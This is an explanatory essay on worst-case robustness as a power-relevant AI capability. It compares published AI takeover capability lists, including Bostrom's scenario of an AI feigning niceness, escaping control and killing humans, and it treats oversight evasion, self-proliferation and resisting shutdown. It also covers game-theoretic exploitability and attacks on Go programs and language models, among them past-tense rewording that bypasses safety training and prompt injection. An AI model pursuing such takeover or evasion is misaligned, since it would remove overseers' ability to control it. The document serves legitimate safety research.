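# Worst-case robustness as a power-relevant capability of AI systems

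## Capability lists and the skills they count

Worst-case robustness is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs against the most damaging opponent within some stated class. That opponent has studied the system to learn where it goes wrong, and steers it there. People who worry about AI systems gaining power over humans have mostly concentrated instead on capability lists, which are inventories of abilities that might let a system gain power or escape human control. The entries are skills such as hacking, persuasion, planning and designing new technology, and a system rates highly if it can do impressive things.

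Whether the lists should also count worst-case robustness is an open question. The question has some practical importance because an AI system trying to gain power would face people trying to stop it, and programs that play the board game Go far better than any human have still lost to opponents who knew how to exploit a weakness.

A club tennis player illustrates the difference between peak skill, average-case skill and worst-case robustness. Her peak skill is the best performance she reaches at a kind of task, such as serving, where on a good day she is the best in the county. Her average-case skill is her expected performance over a stated range of ordinary opponents, and one measure of it is that she beats forty-five of the fifty other members she plays in a season. Now suppose a mediocre member she usually beats spends a weekend watching videos of her matches and notices that she cannot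 return a high, slow ball to her backhand. From then on he plays only that shot and wins nine matches out of ten. Her worst-case robustness against amateurs with a weekend to study video of her matches is a one-in-ten chance of winning.

The tennis player's worst case depends on who her opponent is and what he knows, not on whether she is having a bad day. Her season's record barely reflects her weakness against high balls, because if one opponent in fifty can exploit it, her expected share of wins falls only from 90% to about 88%. Her serve is as good as ever. Her worst case also depends on which opponents are included. A professional with a coach and a month to prepare would probably find more than one weakness, while a beginner who had never seen her play would find none. If word of the high ball spreads through the club, her average will start to fall towards her worst case.

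### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known capability list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose sixth chapter asks what an AI would have to be good at in order to take control of the world. Bostrom's word for these skills is superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives six of them along with what each is for:

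- Intelligence amplification lets the AI raise its own intelligence.
- Strategizing serves for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation gets the AI out of human control, wins it support and moves people towards the courses of action it favours.
- Hacking gets it hardware, money and infrastructure by theft, and is a second way out of human control.
- Technology research produces military force, surveillance or space transport.
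- Economic productivity earns money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The same hacking ability might therefore be a superpower in one decade and unremarkable in the next, once everyone else's tools and defences have improved. But he compares only levels of skill, and none of the six headings covers the possibility that someone in the rest of civilization has found a flaw in how the AI strategizes or hacks.

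The phrase "overcoming opposition" comes closest to describing resistance to exploitation. In the reading group's discussion, one participant worried about a trading program so good that it gathered a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets, or make people trade in person and on paper, before it tolerated that. A program that predicted the closure and moved its money in time would be overcoming opposition. But a rival fund could instead probe the program with small orders until it found a pattern of prices on which the program reliably buys high and sells low, then repeat the pattern until the money was gone. Withstanding this attack would be resistance to exploitation. A broad reading of "overcoming opposition" covers both cases, but nothing in the summary indicates that the phrase is meant to include the second.

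Bostrom's argument does not need a complete list, because he thinks an AI with some narrow skills could develop others. For example, strong ability in AI research might let it build its own social skills. The chapter's takeover scenario relies on this. Researchers first make a "seed" AI that increasingly helps to improve itself. The AI then does most of the work of improving itself and perhaps develops whatever superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

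The chapter also defines a "wise singleton sustainability threshold", the set of capabilities with which an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and unopposed. Bostrom thinks this threshold is low and that human intelligence already suffices to pass it. Worst-case robustness could not matter for this threshold, because an unopposed agent has no opponents who could exploit it.

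The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a supercomputer and a person to the one between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse. His objection is general, and he does not mention exploitable weaknesses as a reason the gain in power might be smaller.

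The superpowers are supposed to lead to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else, in technology and other respects, that is large enough for complete world domination. This advantage is also relative. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be insufficient today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of it, "perhaps requiring unassailability by existing or future attacks". Unassailability is a very demanding worst-case standard, since it includes attacks that nobody has yet thought of, but it applies to the position the AI has to reach and not to the skills for getting there. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage or an unassailable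 position, for example by wrecking civilization and perishing in the process.

### What the later lists were made for

Some later writers kept Bostrom's purpose. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* tries to identify the point at which humanity would have "lost the game" to AI agents. It focuses on "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The author places that point at the creation of such an agent with goals incompatible with human interests and no enforced limits on its capabilities. The essay lists only three capabilities, which the author offers as a minimum for present conditions. As with Bostrom's superpowers, the standard depends on the opposition. An AI sealed inside a simulation that cannot affect the outside world has no strategic power by this definition, however clever it is. One commenter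 pointed out that people with their own AI tools would be harder to outdo, so the threshold might keep rising and stay ahead of AI systems. The author accepted this as possible in principle, but expected AI systems to be able to adopt many of the same improvements.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wrote another list, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, to help developers and regulators decide which tests to run before training a model further or releasing it. They distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what harm a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it has a propensity to do it. Their table lists nine capabilities for the first kind of evaluation to test. As a rule of thumb, they recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals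 are wrong. They describe most of the entries as offensive, meaning useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and they deliberately leave out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text. An ability's absence from the table is therefore only weak evidence that they thought it unimportant.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) surveys research on general-purpose AI for policymakers. It lists ten "control-undermining capabilities" that researchers, often at leading AI companies, had already proposed. According to the report, experts disagree about which combinations, if any, would be enough to undermine human control, and the answer depends on where people deploy a system and what safeguards surround it. With better oversight, a system would need greater capabilities to undermine control. Before releasing its o1 models, OpenAI ran or commissioned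 evaluations of all ten capabilities.

The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), has a shorter table of seven capabilities, which it describes as non-exhaustive. The table no longer includes AI development, offensive hacking or general research, although the chapter still discusses hacking. "Oversight evasion" has replaced "scheming". The report now treats capabilities as one of three factors required for humans to lose control, along with a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so.

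The most recent of these documents, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), is a failure-mode analysis. It traces possible routes to human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human influence, and the barriers that would have to fail along each. For the route on which an AI acts more or less independently, it covers five "operational dimensions". Only some of these are abilities, because autonomy and access depend largely on what people permit a system to do. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the five are not a checklist, since a system with little autonomy could still help a malicious user, and one brief action could do lasting damage.

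A list's purpose affects what it can reasonably leave out. People choosing evaluations want early warning, so they need to know whether a model can help build a weapon even if a clever opponent could easily confuse it, because the person misusing the model may never face such an opponent. But someone arguing that an AI could take over the world has to explain how it would get through a long conflict with opponents who are free to study it. That requires assuming that the AI has no weaknesses they could exploit or that it would fix them in time.

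### The entries compared

None of the six lists has an entry for resisting exploitation. The table gives the entries of each, with the wording that comes closest.

| List | Entries | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence 8* | Intelligence amplification; strategizing; social manipulation; hacking; technology research; economic productivity | "overcoming opposition" (strategizing) |
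| *Not all capabilities will be created equal* | Modelling and predicting the world, especially people; social skills; robust planning and resource acquisition | "adjust plans fluidly as situations change" (planning) |
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Cyber-offense; deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy; weapons acquisition; long-horizon planning; AI development; situational awareness; self-proliferation | "in light of unexpected obstacles or adversaries" (long-horizon planning) |
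| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Agent capabilities; deception; scheming; theory of mind; situational awareness; persuasion; autonomous replication and adaptation; AI development; offensive cyber capabilities; general research and development | "evading oversight" (scheming) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Agentic capabilities; deception; theory of mind; situational awareness; oversight evasion; persuasion; autonomous replication and adaptation | "in spite of obstacles" (agentic capabilities) |
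| Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) | Capability; autonomy; access; persistence; strategic competence | "adapt when initial actions fail" (strategic competence) |

Most of the capability-list entries closest to worst-case robustness are about planning. They describe a system that changes course when it meets a difficulty, as a tennis player might start running round high balls to hit forehands if she noticed that they gave her trouble. This ability is relevant to resisting exploitation, but the difficulty can be a missing password or a broken server rather than an adversary who has studied the system. Only Shevlane and colleagues use the word "adversaries" in the entry itself. A system can also adapt after its first actions fail only if it notices and survives that failure.

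In the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, the entry on agents ended with goals "that require operating across multiple domains", a standard of breadth. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it ends with goals achieved "in spite of obstacles", which is closer to a standard of difficulty. The chapter containing the newer table adds that an AI system would need to be able to prevent its deployers and others from carrying out countermeasures, and that one capable of "effective self-defence" could be difficult to contain. The report does not define self-defence, but the examples next to it are copying code and model weights to new hardware, and offensive abilities that would deter or stop people from regaining control.

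The same chapter also uses "robustness" in a sense that is easy to confuse with worst-case robustness. Loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, and the report judged in early 2026 that this degree of "integration and robustness" was beyond the systems of the time. Robustness here means holding up through a long and messy task, rather than withstanding a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail.

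A second group of entries does involve an opponent, the people overseeing the system. Deception, scheming and oversight evasion are abilities to get past someone who is looking for misbehaviour. Shevlane and colleagues also include, under cyber-offense, skill at evading detection and response by humans and software. Situational awareness, which covers a system's ability to tell whether it is being tested, might protect it against some traps. The lists therefore contain parts of what a hard-to-exploit system would need, but they don't specify how good the overseer is. The entry for oversight evasion would be the same for a system that slips past one simulated monitor in a laboratory as for one that could slip past a team of experts who had spent a year studying its habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some idea of the standard reached at the time, reporting that systems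 that showed such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

Most entries in the table of Shevlane and colleagues take the form "the model can" do something: discover vulnerabilities, impersonate a human, break out of its local environment. One convincing success makes such a statement true, which suits a measure of peak skill. A few parts of the table require more than one success. The political strategy entry gives high scores in forecasting competitions as an example, and those scores are averages over many questions. Under long-horizon planning, the model's planning should carry over to new settings without relying heavily on trial and error. No entry concerns the lowest score that a determined opponent could force.

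### Where resistance to exploitation appears instead

The people who made these lists knew that others can trick AI systems, but they dealt with this under other headings. Shevlane and colleagues include, among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for, whether a model "resists malicious users' attempts to access its dangerous capabilities". Their scheme therefore counts resistance to this kind of manipulation as a sign of safety, in the part that measures propensities. They leave tests of accuracy and robustness to existing kinds of evaluation because these address a different danger, that a model will perform an important task incompetently.

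The safety reports similarly focus on harm to users and the public. In a passage on the causes of misalignment, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 suggests that faulty generalisation from training may explain why users can manipulate systems into complying with harmful requests. In a passage on why testing before release cannot anticipate every failure, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that rewording a harmful request, for instance into the past tense, can bypass a model's safety training. It also warns that when one model runs many applications, a single vulnerability can cause failures in all of them. None of these passages considers how the same weakness would hinder an AI system that was trying to gain power over people who knew about it.

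Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to including worst-case robustness. Their strategic competence explicitly concerns acting where other agents respond, and it includes both anticipating those responses and adapting to them. They point out that humans, institutions and other systems can "oppose, redirect, or interrupt consequential activity". Redirecting is closer to exploitation than opposing or interrupting, since it uses the system's behaviour instead of blocking it. They also expect anyone who proposes a scenario in which an AI adapts successfully to human resistance to explain why it would have the abilities to do so.

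They summarise the five dimensions in a formula for the potential of an autonomous system to produce consequential effects,

$$\Pi_{\text{auto}} = g(C, A, X, P, S),$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ autonomy, $X$ external access, $P$ persistence and $S$ strategic competence. They leave the function $g$ open and do not assume that every factor must be high, that the factors are independent, or that more of one always means more danger. To get from this potential to the risk from a misaligned system they add two further terms, $M_a$ for how far the system's behaviour departs from what its designers intended and $W$ for the weakness of the safeguards around it. So weaknesses on the human side, which an AI might get past, have a symbol of their own. Weaknesses on the AI's side, which humans might use, have none, and would have to enter the formula through $S$ or $C$.

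## What worst-case robustness means

Representing an AI system's weaknesses with their own symbol would require an exact definition, and game theory provides most of one. Let $u(s, o)$ be the average payoff of strategy $s$ against opponent $o$, taken over chance. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance and depend on everything that has happened so far, so a program that learns during play still counts as a single strategy.

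Average-case skill is the expected value of $u$ when the opponent comes from some distribution $D$, such as the membership of a tennis club:

$$\text{Average}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\,[u(s, o)].$$

Worst-case performance is the least that $s$ earns against any opponent in a class $O$:

$$\text{Worst}(s) = \min_{o \in O} u(s, o).$$

For the tennis player, $O$ was the set of amateurs with a weekend to study her, $u$ was her chance of winning, and the minimum was one in ten.

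In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, the strategy that hurts $s$ most is also the one that is best for the opponent, called the best response to $s$. In other contests, the most harmful strategy can differ from the best response. A thief wants the money and may not care how much other damage he does, so the minimum can overstate the danger from opponents who pursue their own interests.

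### Exploitability

A low minimum does not always mean that a strategy is weak, because some games are unfair to one side. Game theorists allow for this with the value of the game, $v$, which is the most that a player in a given position can guarantee by playing optimally. Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee:

$$\text{Expl}(s) = v - \min_{o} u(s, o),$$

where $o$ now ranges over every possible opponent. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, use this definition for two-player poker. Nobody could compute the value of each seat in the version of poker they studied, but if the players swap seats the advantages cancel, so they could compare a strategy for both seats with zero.

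Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work by hand. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against someone who always plays paper, her rocks lose, her papers tie and her scissors win, so she earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) = -0.25$$

per round. The table compares her with a player who chooses all three equally often.

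| Opponent | Earnings of the player who favours rock | Earnings of the uniform player |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses uniformly at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 | 0 |

Against any other fixed mixture, she earns a weighted average of the last three rows, so the worst she can do is −0.25. The game is fair, so its value is zero and her exploitability is 0.25, while the uniform player's is zero. Games against random opponents would never reveal this difference, and in a club with more scissors players than paper players, the player who favours rock would look better.

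The uniform strategy is also the game's Nash equilibrium strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only his own. In two-player zero-sum games the link with exploitability is exact. Suppose the players use $s_1$ and $s_2$, and add up what each could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\big[\max_{s} u_1(s, s_2) - u_1(s_1, s_2)\big] + \big[\max_{s} u_2(s_1, s) - u_2(s_1, s_2)\big].$$

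Player 1's gain is player 2's loss, so the two subtracted terms cancel, leaving $\text{Expl}(s_1) + \text{Expl}(s_2)$. The strategies form an equilibrium exactly when this sum is zero, which requires both to be unexploitable because neither exploitability can be negative. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses half of this sum to score game-playing programs, because brittle programs can score well against a fixed set of opponents if they happen to exploit those opponents' flaws. With three or more players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, an equilibrium strategy no longer comes with a guarantee. It is a best response if the other players keep to their part of the equilibrium, but they may not.

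An unexploitable strategy can still win little. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had forty-three programs from two old programming competitions, some of them deliberately weak, play matches of 1,000 rounds. The uniform player broke even, because choosing each move with equal probability gives an expected score of zero against any opponent. The best program, Greenberg, won an average of 288 points a match by predicting its opponents' moves, and even its worst opponent in the group beat it by fewer than 4 points. Phasenbott averaged 232 points but lost 112 to its worst opponent, while Shofar averaged 152 and lost only 17. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither the average score nor the worst loss is enough to judge a player by. The same goes for a system trying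 to gain power. It needs to take something from its opponents as well as avoid losing to them, and uniform play would only achieve the second.

### Why the class of opponents needs limits

In rock-paper-scissors, $O$ can include every conceivable opponent without causing a problem. In Go, it would then include a perfect player, who would presumably beat both a beginner and the best existing program almost every time. The beginner and the program would have nearly the same worst case, so the measure would barely distinguish them. Outside games, an unrestricted class would include an opponent who guesses every password on the first attempt.

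Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the general objection. His subject is whether artificial general intelligence has a coherent definition, and one candidate he considers is a guarantee that a system scores at least some threshold $\theta$ on every task in a family $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\inf_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta,$$

where $\Pi$ is the score of system $A$ on task $\tau$ with resources $B$. If the family is rich enough, he argues, either no system can meet the guarantee or the guarantee is vacuous. The minimum is also unstable. Adding one task chosen to be bad for the system drags the minimum down to the score on that task, however well the system does on all the others. Majumdar therefore gives up worst cases and works with averages over a stated distribution of tasks.

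Average scores are a poor substitute for worst-case scores in contests, because the opponent influences which situations arise. One of Majumdar's own results shows that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average score over all possible distributions equals the score on the worst task. An opponent who can choose the distribution can therefore lower the average to that score.

It is better to keep the minimum and limit the opponents. Majumdar similarly defines robustness as stable performance under every change in a named family of changes to the tasks. He concludes that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies this family. His supporting theorem is too strong as written, because it treats any failure with positive probability as a refutation, even though his definition permits failures up to a certain rate. But the need to name the family does not depend on this mistake.

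### What a threat model has to specify

The usual way to limit the opponents is a threat model, which states what an opponent knows, what it may do and what resources it has. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, treats a claim about an attack as meaningful only if it comes with a threat model. It also does not count a test of one fixed attack on one fixed defence as evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence and can adapt.

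Researchers usually describe an opponent's knowledge of a system by three levels of access. An opponent with black-box access has only a general idea of how the system works. One with gray-box access can also give it inputs and observe what it does, and one with white-box access has its source code and its weights, the numbers set by training. An AI system's developer normally has white-box access and can practice attacks on as many copies as it can afford to run. A system that strangers find hard to exploit may therefore be much easier for its developer to exploit, and the developer is one of the most likely opponents of a system that is trying to escape control.

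A small piece of knowledge can help an opponent a great deal. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had language models play matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the version with even payoffs, a player who wants to match should choose each option half the time. One model, Gemma 4, did so overall. But Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the options, and when the model reasoned before answering, it chose the first one listed in all 1,440 of its replies. An opponent who knew the order could have won every round, even though the choices would have looked perfectly mixed to an opponent who knew only the overall frequencies.

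The threat model also has to define what the opponent may do. In research on image classifiers, a common rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, so that the picture looks much the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attacks on language models have no comparable limit. Researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, and sometimes let the attacker retrain the model. In Go, the rules already limit the opponent to legal moves. A struggle over control of a company or a country has fewer agreed limits, so anyone assessing an AI system's robustness there would have to decide whether the opponent may use bribery or sabotage, or cut off the electricity.

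The measured worst case also depends on the adversary budget, which is the computing power, time, attempts and access the opponent has for finding a weakness. This is true even in rock-paper-scissors. The forty-three programs lost an average of 316 points a match to whichever program in the group beat them by the most. When Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each of the forty-three and used the result of the most successful one, the average loss rose to 420.

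A tester can also measure how large a budget an opponent needs. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting the number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a chosen share of harmful requests, such as 90%. Two attacks with the same success rate on a single attempt can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one attack has a 10% chance of working on any request each time the attacker tries it. After 22 attempts per request, it will have worked on about 90% of them. Another attack that always works on 10% of the requests and never on the rest has the same success rate on the first attempt, but it will not reach 90% with any number of attempts.

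Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. Losing a game of Go clearly does, but whether a language model's output is "harmful" is partly a matter of judgement. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage may get harmful text back, but as Rando and colleagues note, this reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or goals. Making a robot somewhat worse at its job is a different risk from making it carry out an action the attacker chose. For a system trying to gain power, the failures that matter might be losing its money, revealing its plans or letting its opponents shut it down, and it could be robust against one of these but not the others.

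### Three definitions from Go, and a lower bar

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose three definitions of robustness for settings where nobody can compute exploitability exactly. They devised the definitions for their experiments on Go programs but intend the core ideas to apply to AI agents more generally.

Human robustness means, roughly, that an opponent cannot make the system fail in ways that a competent human would avoid. Suppose an all-knowing observer watches the system and can hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is human-robust in a given environment if that person, without hindsight, would never consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer chooses when to step in, so the human doesn't have to foresee the system's blunders. "Consistently and intentionally" rules out luck, as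 when a Go beginner happens to spoil a trap by wasting moves on capturing stones that were already lost. A human-robust system can still lose to a much stronger opponent, provided the human could not have saved the game.

The definition of human robustness must also limit the class of opponents. Tseng and colleagues imagine a nearly all-powerful opponent who does everything possible to make the system fail, but resigns as soon as he detects that a human is making the decisions. No feasible AI system could be human-robust against him, so the definition applies to a stated environment rather than to all possible environments.

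Training-compute robustness is the amount of computation needed to train an adversary that reliably beats the system. For a strategy $\pi$ and a level $p$ it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\},$$

where $C(\alpha)$ is the computation used to train the adversary $\alpha$, which may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. At the 50% level the answer is never more than the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because repeating the same training produces an equal opponent. With white-box access it is zero, because the attacker can simply copy $\pi$ and break even without having found any weakness. Tseng and colleagues also divide the figure by the cost of training $\pi$, which allows comparisons between systems of different sizes. In practice they can only put a ceiling on it, since a cheaper method of attack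 may exist that nobody has tried.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a system's share of wins against a given adversary rises as the system gets more computation per move. The overall figure is the slowest such rate across the adversaries in the threat model. A natural baseline is how quickly the system overtakes a copy of itself whose thinking time stays fixed. If it improves much more slowly against the adversary, thinking longer is not an effective way to correct the weakness. The definition matters most in contests with time to think. A weakness that disappears after an hour's computation may do little harm in a negotiation that lasts weeks, but could be fatal in a cyberattack that is over in minutes.

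Adam Gleave and co-authors at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, set a lower standard in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They consider robustness solved if opponents cannot, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. This standard allows some large errors. Opponents could permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. They could even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as this had no permanent bad effects and they eventually ran out of such tricks.

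The FAR.AI bar suits the question of whether the world could safely rely on such systems, but it fits a struggle for power less well, because there the relevant failure is one that makes the system lose. A system that lost most of its resources for a week might lose the struggle in that week. The bar also concerns harm to the world, not to the system's plans. If investigators tricked a dangerous AI into revealing where it had hidden copies of itself, its bid for power might collapse without any catastrophe for the world.

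### Reliability, unfamiliar conditions and computer security

Several other properties are also called robustness or overlap with worst-case robustness. The closest is everyday reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study how AI agents cope with natural variation and accidental faults, and explicitly exclude attacks. For example, they divide an agent's accuracy when its tools time out by its normal accuracy, and check whether it handles "end my plan" as well as it handles "cancel my subscription".

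An agent can do well on such tests and still have a terrible worst case. Suppose it mishandles one phrasing in a thousand. Ordinary users will find it 99.9% reliable, and even the score it reaches on 99% of requests will look fine. But an attacker who discovers the bad phrasing can use it every time. Conversely, a program that crashes at random in 5% of games, whoever it is playing, is unreliable, but an opponent can't make it crash more often.

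*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes resistance to the worst attack from stability, which is how little a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. A rock-paper-scissors program that always plays rock is perfectly stable, but it loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

Coping with unfamiliar conditions means handling differences between the world and the system's training that nobody arranged in order to harm the system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists such shifts separately from adversarial interference. A new tax law might cause a trading program to make mistakes, but the legislators did not choose its wording for that purpose. A rival who notices the mistakes will try to make as many of the program's trades as possible fall under that law. Many attacks work by leading a system into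 situations it has rarely met, so practice with unfamiliar conditions may improve worst-case robustness. But it offers no guarantee against an opponent who keeps looking for conditions that the practice didn't cover.

Worst-case robustness is also distinct from the security of the computers a system runs on, which depends on measures such as access policies, encryption and monitoring. Stealing a server does not exploit the system's choices, whereas hiding an instruction in an email to make an AI agent transfer $5,000 to the wrong account does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) counts this second kind of attack, called prompt injection, under adversarial robustness. The two kinds of protection still affect each other. For example, a thief who copies a system's weights gains white-box access and can then search for weaknesses in private, with no time limit.

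## How worst-case robustness is measured

Suppose a thief spends a year searching a stolen copy of a system for weaknesses. If he finds a strategy that beats it nine times out of ten, he has shown that its worst case is at least that bad. If he finds nothing, he has shown much less, because a better method or another week of searching might have found a weakness.

The asymmetry follows from the definition of exploitability, which is the value of the game minus the system's lowest payoff against any opponent. No opponent can do more damage than the most damaging one, so for every opponent $o$

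$$v - u(s, o) \le \text{Expl}(s).$$

Every opponent a tester tries gives a lower bound on exploitability, and a better opponent raises the bound. An upper bound is a claim about all possible opponents, including those nobody has thought of, so it requires a proof or a calculation that covers the whole game. The proof is easy for a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with equal probability, but nobody has anything comparable for a strong Go program or a large language model.

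Luck can make even a lower bound too high. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 strategies against the uniform player, for 100 rounds each. None of them has an advantage, but the luckiest will probably finish about 26 points ahead, or 0.26 a round. That is almost exactly what the best strategy averages in the long run against the player who favours rock. The tester can avoid this mistake by picking the best strategy first and then scoring it in fresh games.

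### Exact and learned best responses

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to a victim (the system whose weaknesses the opponent is looking for). It holds the victim's strategy fixed and works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, it calculates the average payoff of every available action, given how the victim will reply, and keeps the action with the highest. If the victim has hidden cards, the computer weights each possible hand by how likely the victim would have been to play this way with it. The result is the highest average payoff any opponent can get against the victim, so a single calculation gives both the lower and the upper bound.

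This calculation has to cover every position the victim could reach. Researchers have done it for one form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, but no-limit poker has around $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$.

For games of that size, Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), train an adversary instead. Because the victim no longer learns, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and search for the best response with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Before each move, the adversary simulates many continuations, using the victim's own move probabilities to predict its replies and a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. An adversary without access to those probabilities could learn to imitate the victim and use the imitation to predict replies, but it would probably be weaker.

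In seven games small enough to check, Timbers and colleagues found that the method won between 95% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would have won against players that roughly approximated an equilibrium. It was less reliable in no-limit poker, a larger game, where it won only 77% of their estimate of what was available against one very simple player, though they think the estimate was probably too high.

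Training an adversary also gives some idea of how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc, a toy version of poker, a player who folds every hand has an exploitability of 1, and a player produced by a few rounds of a standard equilibrium-finding method has an exploitability of 1.01. The two look equally weak by this measure, but the adversary took longer to learn to beat the second player. An opponent with limited resources might exploit only the player who always folds.

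Timbers and colleagues trained two replicas of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The replicas differed in how their networks learned to judge positions, and one beat the other in 77% of their games. An adversary won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger replica and 20% against the weaker one, so the researchers call the weaker replica less exploitable.

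The figures do not support that ranking. A copy of the victim would win half its games, so an adversary that wins 20% or 40% has not shown that the victim has any weakness. The stronger replica beat the weaker one 77% of the time, far more often than the adversary did. The 20% and 40% win rates measure how far one training method got with one budget.

Timbers and colleagues then changed how they trained the adversary. It first played against a version of AlphaZero that simulated only one continuation per move, and they raised that number in steps to the usual 800. This adversary won around 90% of its games. AlphaZero was no more exploitable than before, but the first attempt alone would have made it seem fairly hard to beat.

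### Success against attempts and compute

Measured robustness depends so much on the effort put into attacks that a curve is more useful than a single number. Testers can plot the attack success rate, the share of attacks (or of attack series of a stated length) that make the system fail, against the number of attempts or the computing power used. This also works for language models, which have no game with a known value to compare against.

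*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request one time and answer it the next. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

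The models' ranking also changed with the number of responses per request. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 responses, and more beyond that. A buyer who compared the two at ten responses would have picked the less robust model for a setting where attackers can get 10,000.

A curve that has levelled off describes only one method of attack, so it does not give an upper bound. The handicapped training in Go shows how much a different method can add.

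### Why ratings and fixed opponents miss weaknesses

Most comparisons of game-playing systems use ratings instead. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives every player a number $R$ and predicts results from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The ratings come from games against whoever is in the pool. The tennis player who cannot return high balls wins 90% of her matches, which puts her about 380 points above a typical opponent. If one club member in fifty learns to exploit her, she loses only about 30 of those points. A member who now beats her nine times in ten would still be rated far below her, so the formula would predict that he loses.

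A single rating per player also cannot represent non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. For example, three programs that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively would end up with the same Elo rating. Elo would then predict an even match between any two of them, although one always beats the other.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses language models to write and revise game-playing programs, keeping the versions that do well. To compare the result with fifteen established algorithms, the paper replaces Elo with a ranking method that can handle cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But the ranking covers only the sixteen algorithms in the tournament, so a weakness that none of them exploits does not affect it.

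They therefore also calculated exact exploitability in three small games. This was an independent test because the selection process had rewarded only good results against a fixed opponent at each stage, not low exploitability. Most of the new components passed. For example, the improved search procedure reached the same exploitability as the standard one with a tenth to a twentieth of the simulations.

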